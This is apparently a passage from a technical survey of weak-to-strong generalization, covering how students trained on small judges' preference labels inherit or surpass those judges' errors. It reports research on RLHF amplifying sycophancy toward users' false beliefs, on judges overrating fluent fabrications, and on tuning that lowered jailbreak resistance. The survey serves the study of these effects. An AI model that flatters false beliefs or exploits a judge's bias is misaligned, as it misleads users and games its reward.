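Averaging over many rankings cancels out the weaker model's mistakes only if those mistakes are unrelated to anything the student can detect. If the weaker model prefers longer answers regardless of their content, more rankings only make that preference clearer to the student.

An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases. Its labels mark answers to science questions as right or wrong rather than ranking them, but the same issue arises. OpenAI researchers trained simple classifiers on internal features from a model in the GPT-4 family. The weak classifier used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce all the weak classifier's mistakes. Trained on the weak classifier's labels, the student did little better than the weak classifier, and it agreed with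 the labels more often than the labels were correct.

The researchers then replaced these labels with correct ones, flipping just enough at random to match the original accuracy. This time the student did much better than its labels. When they added random flips to the weak classifier's labels, the student performed roughly as well as the weak classifier itself, having removed the random noise but kept the systematic errors.

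Burns and colleagues also added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's verdict, to make its systematic errors as easy to copy as possible. On average the students recovered 0.2 percent of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks. In another test the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and the students learned this error much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

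Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student surpasses its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest error is one the student can represent. Their result holds for linear students, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful its verdicts are. This is a concern for language models, because a large model can represent many of the regularities behind a small judge's errors.

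Exponential reweighting then enlarges whatever preference the student has learned. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for answers that endorse a user's false belief. Let $q$ be the share of such answers from the reference model, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ for answers that endorse the belief and answers that don't. The best student's share changes by

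$$\Delta q = \frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the example of clear writing, $q$ was 0.3, $m_1$ was 58, $m_0$ was 1 and $Z$ was 18, so the share of clear answers rose by 0.66, to 0.96. If the judge's 60 percent preference had been for endorsing false beliefs, the student would have endorsed them 96 percent of the time. The mechanism that lets a student improve on a noisy judge therefore also lets it exaggerate a judge's bias. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when the reference model gives each kind of answer half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives one kind, so training changes confident behaviour least.

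To see how often this might happen, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

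A larger β means lighter tuning, which limits the damage when the judge greatly overrates a rare answer. In the question about the sky, suppose that D is a fluent fabrication that deserves a reward of 0, but the judge gives it 3. The student's true average reward rises from 0.38 in the reference model to 0.89 at β = 1 and 1.02 at β = 0.5, because training also moves probability from A to C. At β = 0.25 it falls to 0.29, below the reference model's, because 85 percent of the answers are now D.

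### Evidence that the ability was already there

Under the reweighting account, light training should greatly change a model's behaviour when the model already has the ability. In the best-known case, InstructGPT, labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says this effectively increased model size more than a hundredfold on human preference scores, and that he would have been amazed by a fivefold increase. He takes it as evidence of an "alignment overhang", meaning that language models can do more than they show by default. The training took about 300,000 episodes, in each of which the model wrote an answer and received a score. Leike notes that people could have labelled every one by hand.

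The small model did not acquire the large one's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. The hundredfold figure is based on which answers people preferred, and part of the gain came from human demonstrations.

Better evidence for hidden ability is that GPT-3's answers improved considerably, without further training, when Ouyang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. They also tested InstructGPT on kinds of request that were rare in its fine-tuning data. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, although on repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. The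 researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, the small amount of French and code in the fine-tuning data is unlikely to have taught the model either skill.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test because it leaves the large model's parameters unchanged. It uses two versions of a small model, one from before preference tuning and one from after. As in DPO, it scores a piece of text by the ratio of its probability under the tuned version to its probability under the untuned one. In a typical setting, the search keeps four unfinished answers. The large model samples four continuations of each, five tokens long, and the small models score all 16. The search keeps the four best and repeats the process until the answers are complete. Scoring unfinished text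 works because the ratio for the opening of an answer also estimates how good the finished answer is likely to be.

The large model writes every token, so the small models can only choose among text it would have written without them. When a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters guided models of up to 8 billion parameters in summarising Reddit posts, the results nearly matched those of fine-tuning the large models directly. Most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, yet its guidance still improved their summaries.

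Zhou and colleagues also tried 7-billion-parameter guides on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, correcting for length. The guides alone won only about 10 percent of these comparisons. With their help, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 34.4 to 37.9 percent, and GPT-3.5 from 16.0 to 20.1 percent. These gains are modest, but mixing the small models' preferences directly into the large model's probabilities mostly gave results between those of the weak and the strong model.

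These large models had already been through instruction training, so the AlpacaEval result is not evidence about base models. The GPT-2 experiments did use pretrained models, but GPT-2 had learned its preferences from a strong reward model's judgments. They show that a small model can pass on a preference to a much larger one, but not how good that preference is when it comes from a weak judge. Zhou and colleagues also did not establish whether the method helps on tasks with a single correct answer, such as mathematics, where making a model favor answers it already gives may not be enough.

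## How well do models trained on a weak judge's rankings perform?

To test a weak judge most directly, researchers train one copy of a larger model on a small model's preference labels and another copy on human labels for the same pairs. In such experiments on conversations and summaries, the two copies usually perform about equally well. However, the small judges had learned from thousands of human comparisons, and the researchers mostly used another model, not people, to score the larger models. Weak labels look worse in experiments that measure how accurately a model trained on them predicts human judgments.

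### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li trained OPT-125M on the human verdicts for part of Anthropic's conversations, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. OPT-125M then labeled the remaining pairs by picking the answer whose probability DPO had raised more (or lowered less). Each student went through the same two stages using these labels. A second copy of each student used the human verdicts on the same pairs, so only the labels differed.

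The main measure was gold reward. A separate reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored each student's answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores for two students trained on labels from people or from one of three tiny judges. The smaller student, OPT-1.3B, scored 2.22 before any fine-tuning.

| Source of labels | Student OPT-1.3B | Student Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
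| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

With OPT-125M as the judge, the result was similar when the students had up to 13 billion parameters, when the task was summarizing Reddit posts, and when two other reward models scored the outputs. It also held when OPT-125M was trained on only a sixteenth of the human judgments.

Tao and Li conclude that weak labels can outperform human ones, but their repeated runs better support the claim that the two are about equal. Over five random divisions of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, giving standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37, more than twice the difference between the averages. They also had GPT-4 compare answers from the weak-label and human-label versions of five student models on 100 prompts,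 and the win rates were all close to 50 percent. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

Part of the improvement came from imitation. When Tao and Li skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the base model, OPT-1.3B reached 3.83 with weak labels and 3.77 with human ones. Preference tuning alone produced about 60 percent of the gain from both stages combined.

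### Where the judge and people disagreed

OPT-125M agreed with the human verdict on only 60.6 percent of the pairs it labeled, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. To see why these labels worked so well, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where judge and human agreed and on those where they disagreed. As a control, they took the human labels, reversed 39.4 percent of them at random and divided the pairs the same way.

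| Labels | All pairs | Only pairs that match the human verdict | Only pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OPT-125M | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.01 |
| Human, 39.4 percent reversed at random | 3.91 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

When both agreed with people equally often, the judge's labels did far less harm than labels with random errors. A student trained only on the judge's disagreements with people improved from 2.22 to 4.01, while one trained only on randomly reversed labels ended up worse than the untrained model.

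OPT-125M disagreed with the human mostly on pairs whose answers were similar in quality. The quality delta of a pair is the difference in quality between its chosen and rejected answers, measured here in gold reward. With the judge's labels, the average delta was 2.27 where OPT-125M agreed with the human and −0.36 where it disagreed. Over all pairs, the average was about 1.2 with the judge's labels and 1.5 with human labels, so the judge's labels preserved roughly 80 percent of the delta. Reversing 39.4 percent of the human labels at random would have preserved about 21 percent, because each reversed pair cancels a correct one.

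GPT-4 also had trouble with the disputed pairs. Tao and Li asked it ten times which answer in each pair was better and recorded the share of votes for the more popular answer. This share averaged 0.84 on a sample of pairs where the judge and the human agreed, and 0.66 on pairs where they disagreed. Ten coin flips would give 0.62 on average, so GPT-4's verdicts on many of the disputed pairs were close to random.

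The gold reward model agreed with OPT-125M on 44.3 percent of the pairs that OPT-125M and the human labelers ranked differently. In one example, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human labeler preferred a reply that was only a question about whether the user meant benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M ranked higher a reply recommending kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The gold reward model scored the list of vegetables 6.82 and the question 3.25. Tao and Li infer that the human labels are also unreliable. That is plausible, but the reward model is an imperfect judge too and may share some of OPT-125M's preferences, such as favouring a direct answer over a question.

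### Weighting pairs by the judge's confidence

If a weak judge makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, training should rely less on those pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) introduces confidence-weighted preference optimization, which weights each pair by how confident the judge is.

They first train a small language model as a reward model on human comparisons. The judge then scores both answers in each unlabeled pair. If $s_w$ is the higher score and $s_l$ the lower, the pair's weight is

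$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Training multiplies the student's loss on the pair, for example its DPO loss, by $C$. If the judge scores two answers 2 and 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the weight is 0.46. A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so the pair with the widest gap counts 18 times as much as the pair with the narrowest.

If the judge's estimated probabilities are accurate, its chance of error on a pair is $e = 1 - \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, and the formula gives the pair a weight of $1 - 2e$. In the earlier analysis, random errors shrink a preference by the same factor, so each pair's weight is proportional to how much of the true preference its label retains.

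Afzali and colleagues measured gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the tuned student's answer above the answer of the SFT model it started from. A score of 50 percent means no improvement. In the main experiments, the judge trained on 30 percent of the human-labeled pairs, and the students trained on the other 70 percent, using either the human labels or the judge's. One experiment paired an OPT-125M judge with an OPT-13B student, and the other paired a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. Each pair was tested with DPO and two variants of it, which gave six comparisons, each averaged over three datasets.

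In these six comparisons, models trained on unweighted weak labels, produced with Tao and Li's recipe, scored between 0.9 points below and 1.1 points above models trained on human labels, which agrees with Tao and Li's result. Models trained with confidence weighting beat those trained on human labels every time, by 1.9 to 6.4 points and by 3.3 points on average.

Some of this advantage may come from a better judge. On the combined helpful and harmless conversations, OPT-125M agreed with people 63.8 percent of the time when trained as a reward model, but only 52.1 percent with Tao and Li's recipe. Using the labels' confidence helped even when the judge stayed the same. With labels from the improved judge, OPT-1.3B averaged 66.7 percent when trained on all of them, 70.0 percent when trained on only the 30 percent with the highest confidence, and 71.8 percent when trained on all of them weighted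 by confidence.

In the best-known result, Afzali and colleagues trained the judge on 20 percent of the human labels and the student, with weighting, on the judge's labels for the rest. The student scored 70.3 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for one trained with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. They ran each experiment only once because of the computing required, and a difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the weak labels were better. What appears to be the same 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on the same kind of human labels scored 64.4 percent in one of their comparisons and 71.5 percent in another. With 30 percent of the human labels, students trained with weighting beat those trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, but lost by 2 points on the combined conversations with OPT-1.3B.

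Human labels in this collection can be close to meaningless. In one pair, both answers read "You're welcome.", yet the dataset marks one as better. The judge disagreed, but its choice had a weight of only 0.03, so it barely affected training. High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct label. In a conversation about avoiding taxes, the judge's choice received a weight of 0.9999, although the human labeler preferred the other answer.

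The judge's training data also affected the students' scores. One judge learned from four harmlessness comparisons for every helpfulness comparison, and another learned from the reverse mixture. Both labeled the same balanced set of pairs. The first judge's student scored 60.5 percent on helpfulness and 61.6 percent on harmlessness, while the second judge's student scored 67.1 and 56.1 percent. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately labeled harmful answers as preferred in some of the judge's training pairs. As the proportion of these pairs rose from 5 to 20 percent, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1 percent.

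### Does a larger judge help?

Tao and Li tried four judges for OPT-1.3B: OPT-125M, another OPT-1.3B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4. The student's gold reward was nearly the same with each of the first three, which they had trained on the human comparisons. GPT-4's labels sometimes led to worse results than OPT-125M's. However, Tao and Li had given GPT-4 only a written prompt, without the dataset's verdicts. The comparison suggests that a few thousand relevant examples can matter more than a judge's size, but it doesn't show that OPT-125M is the better judge in general.

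Afzali and colleagues directly measured how often their judges agreed with people. Increasing the size of their Qwen judge from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement only from 62.5 to 65.7 percent. Adding human examples also helped little after the first 30 percent of the data. OPT-125M averaged 60.4 percent agreement after learning from a tenth of the data, 64.8 percent after 30 percent and 64.9 percent after half.

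Lee and colleagues tested judges that had no training on human comparisons for the task. The judges were PaLM 2 models that could follow written instructions, and the students were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the student's output to the SFT baseline's.

| Source of feedback | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 64% |
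| Labels from PaLM 2 Large | 71% | 63% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 74% | 66% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred students trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels to students trained on human labels 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on dialogue. On harmless dialogue, where people rated each answer separately, they judged 88 percent of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76 percent after training on human labels and 64 percent for the SFT baseline. Students trained on either kind of label wrote longer answers than the baseline, but still beat it after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

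These results come from human raters, so they are better evidence of what people prefer than a gold reward is. But the smallest judge was the same size as the student. Together with Tao and Li's experiment, the results suggest that judge size matters little for short summaries and conversations, at least when the judge can follow instructions well or has learned from human verdicts. None of these experiments tested a judge that was much weaker than the student and had neither advantage.

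### Judging answers the student has just written

In Tao and Li's experiment and most of Afzali and colleagues' work, the judge ranked answers that existed before training began. To keep improving a student, a developer also needs the judge to rank the student's new answers, and a narrowly trained judge can fail at this.

Afzali and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student write two new answers to each prompt during training, and the weak judge labeled them immediately. On Anthropic's conversations, the student scored 55.1 percent with confidence weighting and 56.3 percent without it. On summaries, it scored 46.2 and 44.1 percent respectively, so it usually did worse than the SFT model it started from. With a separately trained reward model as the judge, the same procedure reached 85.3 percent on conversations and 66.9 percent on summaries.

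That reward model was also built on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the failure. Afzali and colleagues suggest the weak judge had learned to compare only the kinds of answers in its training data. When they mapped the texts by similarity, the student's new answers fell in a different region from the dataset's chosen and rejected answers. Confidence weighting didn't solve the problem, because a judge can be confident about answers unlike those in its training data.

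The direct scores in the table from Lee and colleagues show that a small judge can handle new answers. They had PaLM 2 Extra-Small rate each answer from 1 to 10 while the student trained, averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. If the judge split its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the score before rescaling was 7.5. People preferred the resulting student's summaries 60 percent of the time over those of a student trained through a reward model on the same judge's labels. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the student started from. The judge coped better than the reward model with changes in the student's writing, possibly because it drew on general instruction training instead of a fixed set of comparisons.

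### How much of the gap a reward model recovers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 OpenAI paper, contains the best-known negative result. Burns and colleagues were using weak models as stand-ins for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They wanted to know how close a strong model trained on weak labels could come to the same model trained on correct ones. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

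$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model predicts the human choice in 60 percent of pairs, and the strong model reaches 75 percent when trained on human labels. If the strong model reaches 61.5 percent when trained on weak labels, it has recovered 1.5 points of the 15-point gap, or 10 percent. Zero percent means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 100 percent means weak labels worked as well as human labels.

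Burns and colleagues tested this with base models from the GPT-4 family and OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT. They trained weak models on human judgments, had them label other pairs of responses, and trained stronger reward models on those labels. The strong reward models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap between the weak models and strong models trained on human judgments. They almost never recovered more than 20 percent, even when the weak and strong models were close in size. On language tasks such as sentiment classification and simple reasoning, the strong models recovered more than 20 percent even with very weak labels, and the largest often recovered more than half.

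The students were partly learning the weak models' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its weak model, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovered share, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

Training the student beforehand to predict the answers in the comparison data helped more. This training used both the better and the worse answers and ignored the human verdicts. It raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and combining it with ideal stopping brought the share to 30 to 40 percent. People or stronger models had written some of the answers, so this step may have given the student information that the weak labels lacked. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each labeling data for the next, helped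 on chess puzzles but not with reward models.

### Pairs unlike the training data

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models and added a change of dataset. They used six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small reward model on the labels of half the training pairs, then had it label the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. The small reward models were a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, and each student came from the same family as its judge.

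When the researchers tested students on the dataset they had trained on, the student was more accurate than its judge in nine of 12 cases. On average across the 12, the student was 1.2 points more accurate than the judge and 1.0 point less accurate than the same strong model trained on the dataset's own labels. By these averages, the students recovered a little over half of the gap between the judge and that model, far more than in the OpenAI experiments.

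However, the gap was only 2.2 points, and the recovered share becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen judge was right 87.97 percent of the time, the strong model trained on the dataset's labels 88.05 percent, and the student 88.79 percent. The student gained 0.82 points over the judge where the gap was only 0.08, so its recovered share was more than 1,000 percent. Le and colleagues therefore also report the plain difference in accuracy between student and judge.

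Results were much worse on other datasets, even ones that were also about helpfulness. A Llama student trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 was right 75.7 percent of the time on HelpSteer3's test pairs, but only 54.4 percent of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in the Anthropic data, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and in how their labelers compared answers.

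Le and colleagues tested the students on unfamiliar datasets and compared each with a strong model trained on the test dataset's labels. The students were 6.4 points less accurate on average, but weak labels caused only 1.2 points of that gap. A strong model trained on the original dataset's own labels would still have been 5.2 points behind.

The researchers added a penalty that keeps the student's internal representation of each answer close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points and increased training time by about 14 percent, but the 5.2-point loss from changing datasets remained.

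They also tested how often the reward models picked the best of four answers, where random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time. Students trained without the penalty chose correctly 53.6 percent of the time on the dataset they had trained on. Students trained on the other two helpfulness datasets chose correctly 45.2 and 44.2 percent of the time on the same test.

A weak judge's labels get worse when it is moved to an unfamiliar dataset. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones, such as blurred images. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the strong student was less accurate than the weak classifier. In their language experiments, judges with 0.5 billion parameters learned from helpfulness comparisons and then labeled harmlessness pairs. To address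 the problem, they used several weak models and had the student learn how much to rely on each. In their preference-tuning experiments, this method improved on the best alternative by 33 percent.

### Do the results conflict?

The two papers measure different things, though Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues count how often a reward model chooses the same answer as people, while Tao and Li score the answers that a student writes. Errors on close pairs lower a judge's accuracy as much as errors on obvious pairs, but they harm the student much less. OPT-125M agreed with people only 60.6 percent of the time and still kept 80 percent of the quality difference. Burns and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train a student to write, so they didn't measure how much the missing accuracy would matter.

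The two papers also compare weak labels with different standards. Tao and Li ask whether weak labels work as well as the crowd workers' verdicts, which may be an easy standard to meet if those verdicts are noisy. Human labels set a low standard when Afzali and colleagues trained students on answers from Reddit forums on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Students trained on human labels beat their starting point only 53.9 percent of the time, so matching them would have meant almost no improvement. Students trained on confidence-weighted weak labels beat their starting point 56.6 percent of the time.

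Le and colleagues' students recovered about half of the accuracy gap, compared with about a tenth in Burns and colleagues' earlier work. Le and colleagues' judges and students were much closer in ability and had already been instruction-trained, while Burns and colleagues used base models and sometimes paired models of vastly different sizes. The two studies also used different data, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

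In practice, the size of the gap matters more than the share of it that the student recovers. On the public datasets, a small judge is only a few points less accurate than a much larger one, so its labels can work well even if the student learns little beyond them. A student that recovers 10 percent of a 2-point gap loses 1.8 points of accuracy, but with a 20-point gap it loses 18. Wide gaps are more likely in mathematics, long programs and specialist questions, because a small judge may not be able to follow the answers. None of these experiments had a weak judge label such answers and then measured what the student could write.

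## Can a model learn from answers worse than its own?

Tao and Li's tiny judge ranked answers from a much larger model, so the student still had good text to learn from. Geng and colleagues instead had two small models write the answers, assumed that the larger one had written the better answer, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the pairs. The student improved about as much as it did on pairs from far stronger models. But in the same project, students trained to imitate weak answers usually got worse.

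### The delta learning hypothesis

Preference tuning teaches a model the difference between two answers, so a student that already writes better than the chosen answer may still improve by moving further in the same direction, away from the rejected one. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality between the two answers.

Their formal version uses a function $\mu(x, y)$ for how good an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, by whatever measure the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

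1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it hurts the student or at best does nothing.
2. Preference tuning on the pair makes the student better than the chosen answer.

This is a claim that such pairs exist. It leaves open which differences between the answers work and how much they can improve a model. Earlier work by Yao and colleagues had suggested the same: in 2024, they improved models with pairs in which both answers were verifiably wrong but one was closer to the truth.

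Geng and colleagues first tried the idea on UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The remaining answers all came from models ranked below the two students, which were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. SFT on the preferred answer from each pair lowered the larger student's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The smaller student's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. This experiment tested weak answers with a strong judge, since GPT-4 had ranked the pairs.

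### Counting bold headings

For a more controlled test, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. They added a request for bold sections to each prompt and had the 3-billion-parameter Llama write answers with an exact number of headings, which a script checked. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, it wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

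| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings, as expected, since it already wrote six. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two made it write 81. The two control runs show that DPO alone did not cause this. Reversing the preference reduced the number to about one, and using answers that did not differ hardly changed it.

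The tuned model put almost every word in bold, and its answer to a question about graph theory had 89 headings, up from 5, which made it useless. The student could learn from the pairs that three headings are better than two, but not when more headings stop helping. The hypothesis needs this kind of extrapolation, because a student has to go beyond the chosen answers to improve on itself. But extrapolation is dangerous whenever the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in something that is good only in moderation.

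General quality is harder to control. To test it, Geng and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama answer 50,000 prompts by always choosing the most likely next token, and paired each answer with one from the 3-billion-parameter version. They then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers, so it never saw a chosen answer better than one it could already write. Its average score across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the order reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is very small, but the direction of the changes fits the hypothesis.

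### Two small models instead of a pool of large ones

The full-scale test used Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3, as its standard. To create the preference data, the institute collected answers to the 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o scored the answers, which accounted for the $10,000 labelling bill. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The institute then used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT.

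Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and student model but replaced everything else. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No human or model judged the answers, which were ranked only by the size of the model that wrote them. Removing duplicate prompts left 264,806 pairs. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data.

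The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks and the scores on two of them: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit.

| Model | Average of 11 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.8 | 66.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 57.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55.5 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
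| Student before preference tuning | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Student, Llama 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Student, Qwen 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 |
| Student, Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Training on pairs from the two small Qwen models worked as well as training on the Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point lead means little because most of it comes from a single benchmark and because Geng and colleagues, following the Tülu 3 team, took the best of five runs with different random seeds.

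In this best run, the chosen answers were not clearly worse than the student's own. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote them scored 57.5 on average, and the student scored 57.2. On a benchmark of competition maths problems, the Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student 31.2, so part of the student's gain there, to 42.6, may be ordinary learning from a model that is better at maths. The other rows are stricter tests. With chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 11.4 points lower than the student on average, the student still gained 2.1 points. IFEval gives an even clearer case within the best run. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 on it, while the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

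One pair of answers shows what the student model could learn. The problem was to find how many cupcakes are left over when a pupil brings 30 for a class of 27, three of whom are absent, plus a teacher and an aide. The 3-billion-parameter model counted 26 people and answered 4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail, or worked through the problem where the smaller one wrote only "Yes".

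### How good is size as a judge?

When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of them. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The difference came mainly from AlpacaEval 2, which penalises long answers, because the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer. The size rule also worked for OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, which improved from 50.0 to 55.0 with the two small Qwen models and to 54.8 with its own strongly supervised preference data.

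The rule needs no new judgments only because someone has already established that the larger model is better. Within one family of models, the larger one usually has better knowledge and reasoning, but it can be worse in other ways. On one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted 49.0 percent of the time and its smaller sibling 77.7 percent. The student's resistance fell from 87.7 to 62.3 percent after it was tuned to prefer the larger model's answers. Tuning on the Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 68.7 percent, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the shared prompts account for part of the decline. The 3-billion-parameter model's weakness probably contributed too, since the pairs marked the less safe model's answers as better.

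### How large the difference has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, using 100,000 prompts, and tuned the same student on each one. To measure the quality delta, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 and took the difference between the pair's average scores.

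The student's results improved as the delta grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its makers built it in a completely different way. The Tülu 3 data and the pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models both had deltas beyond the point where the curve flattens, which may be why they worked equally well. The pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than their delta would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student.

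In preference tuning, the quality of the chosen answers stopped making much difference once the model that wrote them was as good as the student. With SFT, the student improved only when it imitated models stronger than itself, and it improved more the stronger they were. Preference tuning with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. However, this student had already been through SFT on strong answers, so it may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

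Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected answers. The DPO loss allows this because it shrinks as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the student's, since training then discourages the good behaviour in both. They leave open what, besides its size, makes a difference between two answers useful for training.

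### Why the difference between two bad teachers can point the right way

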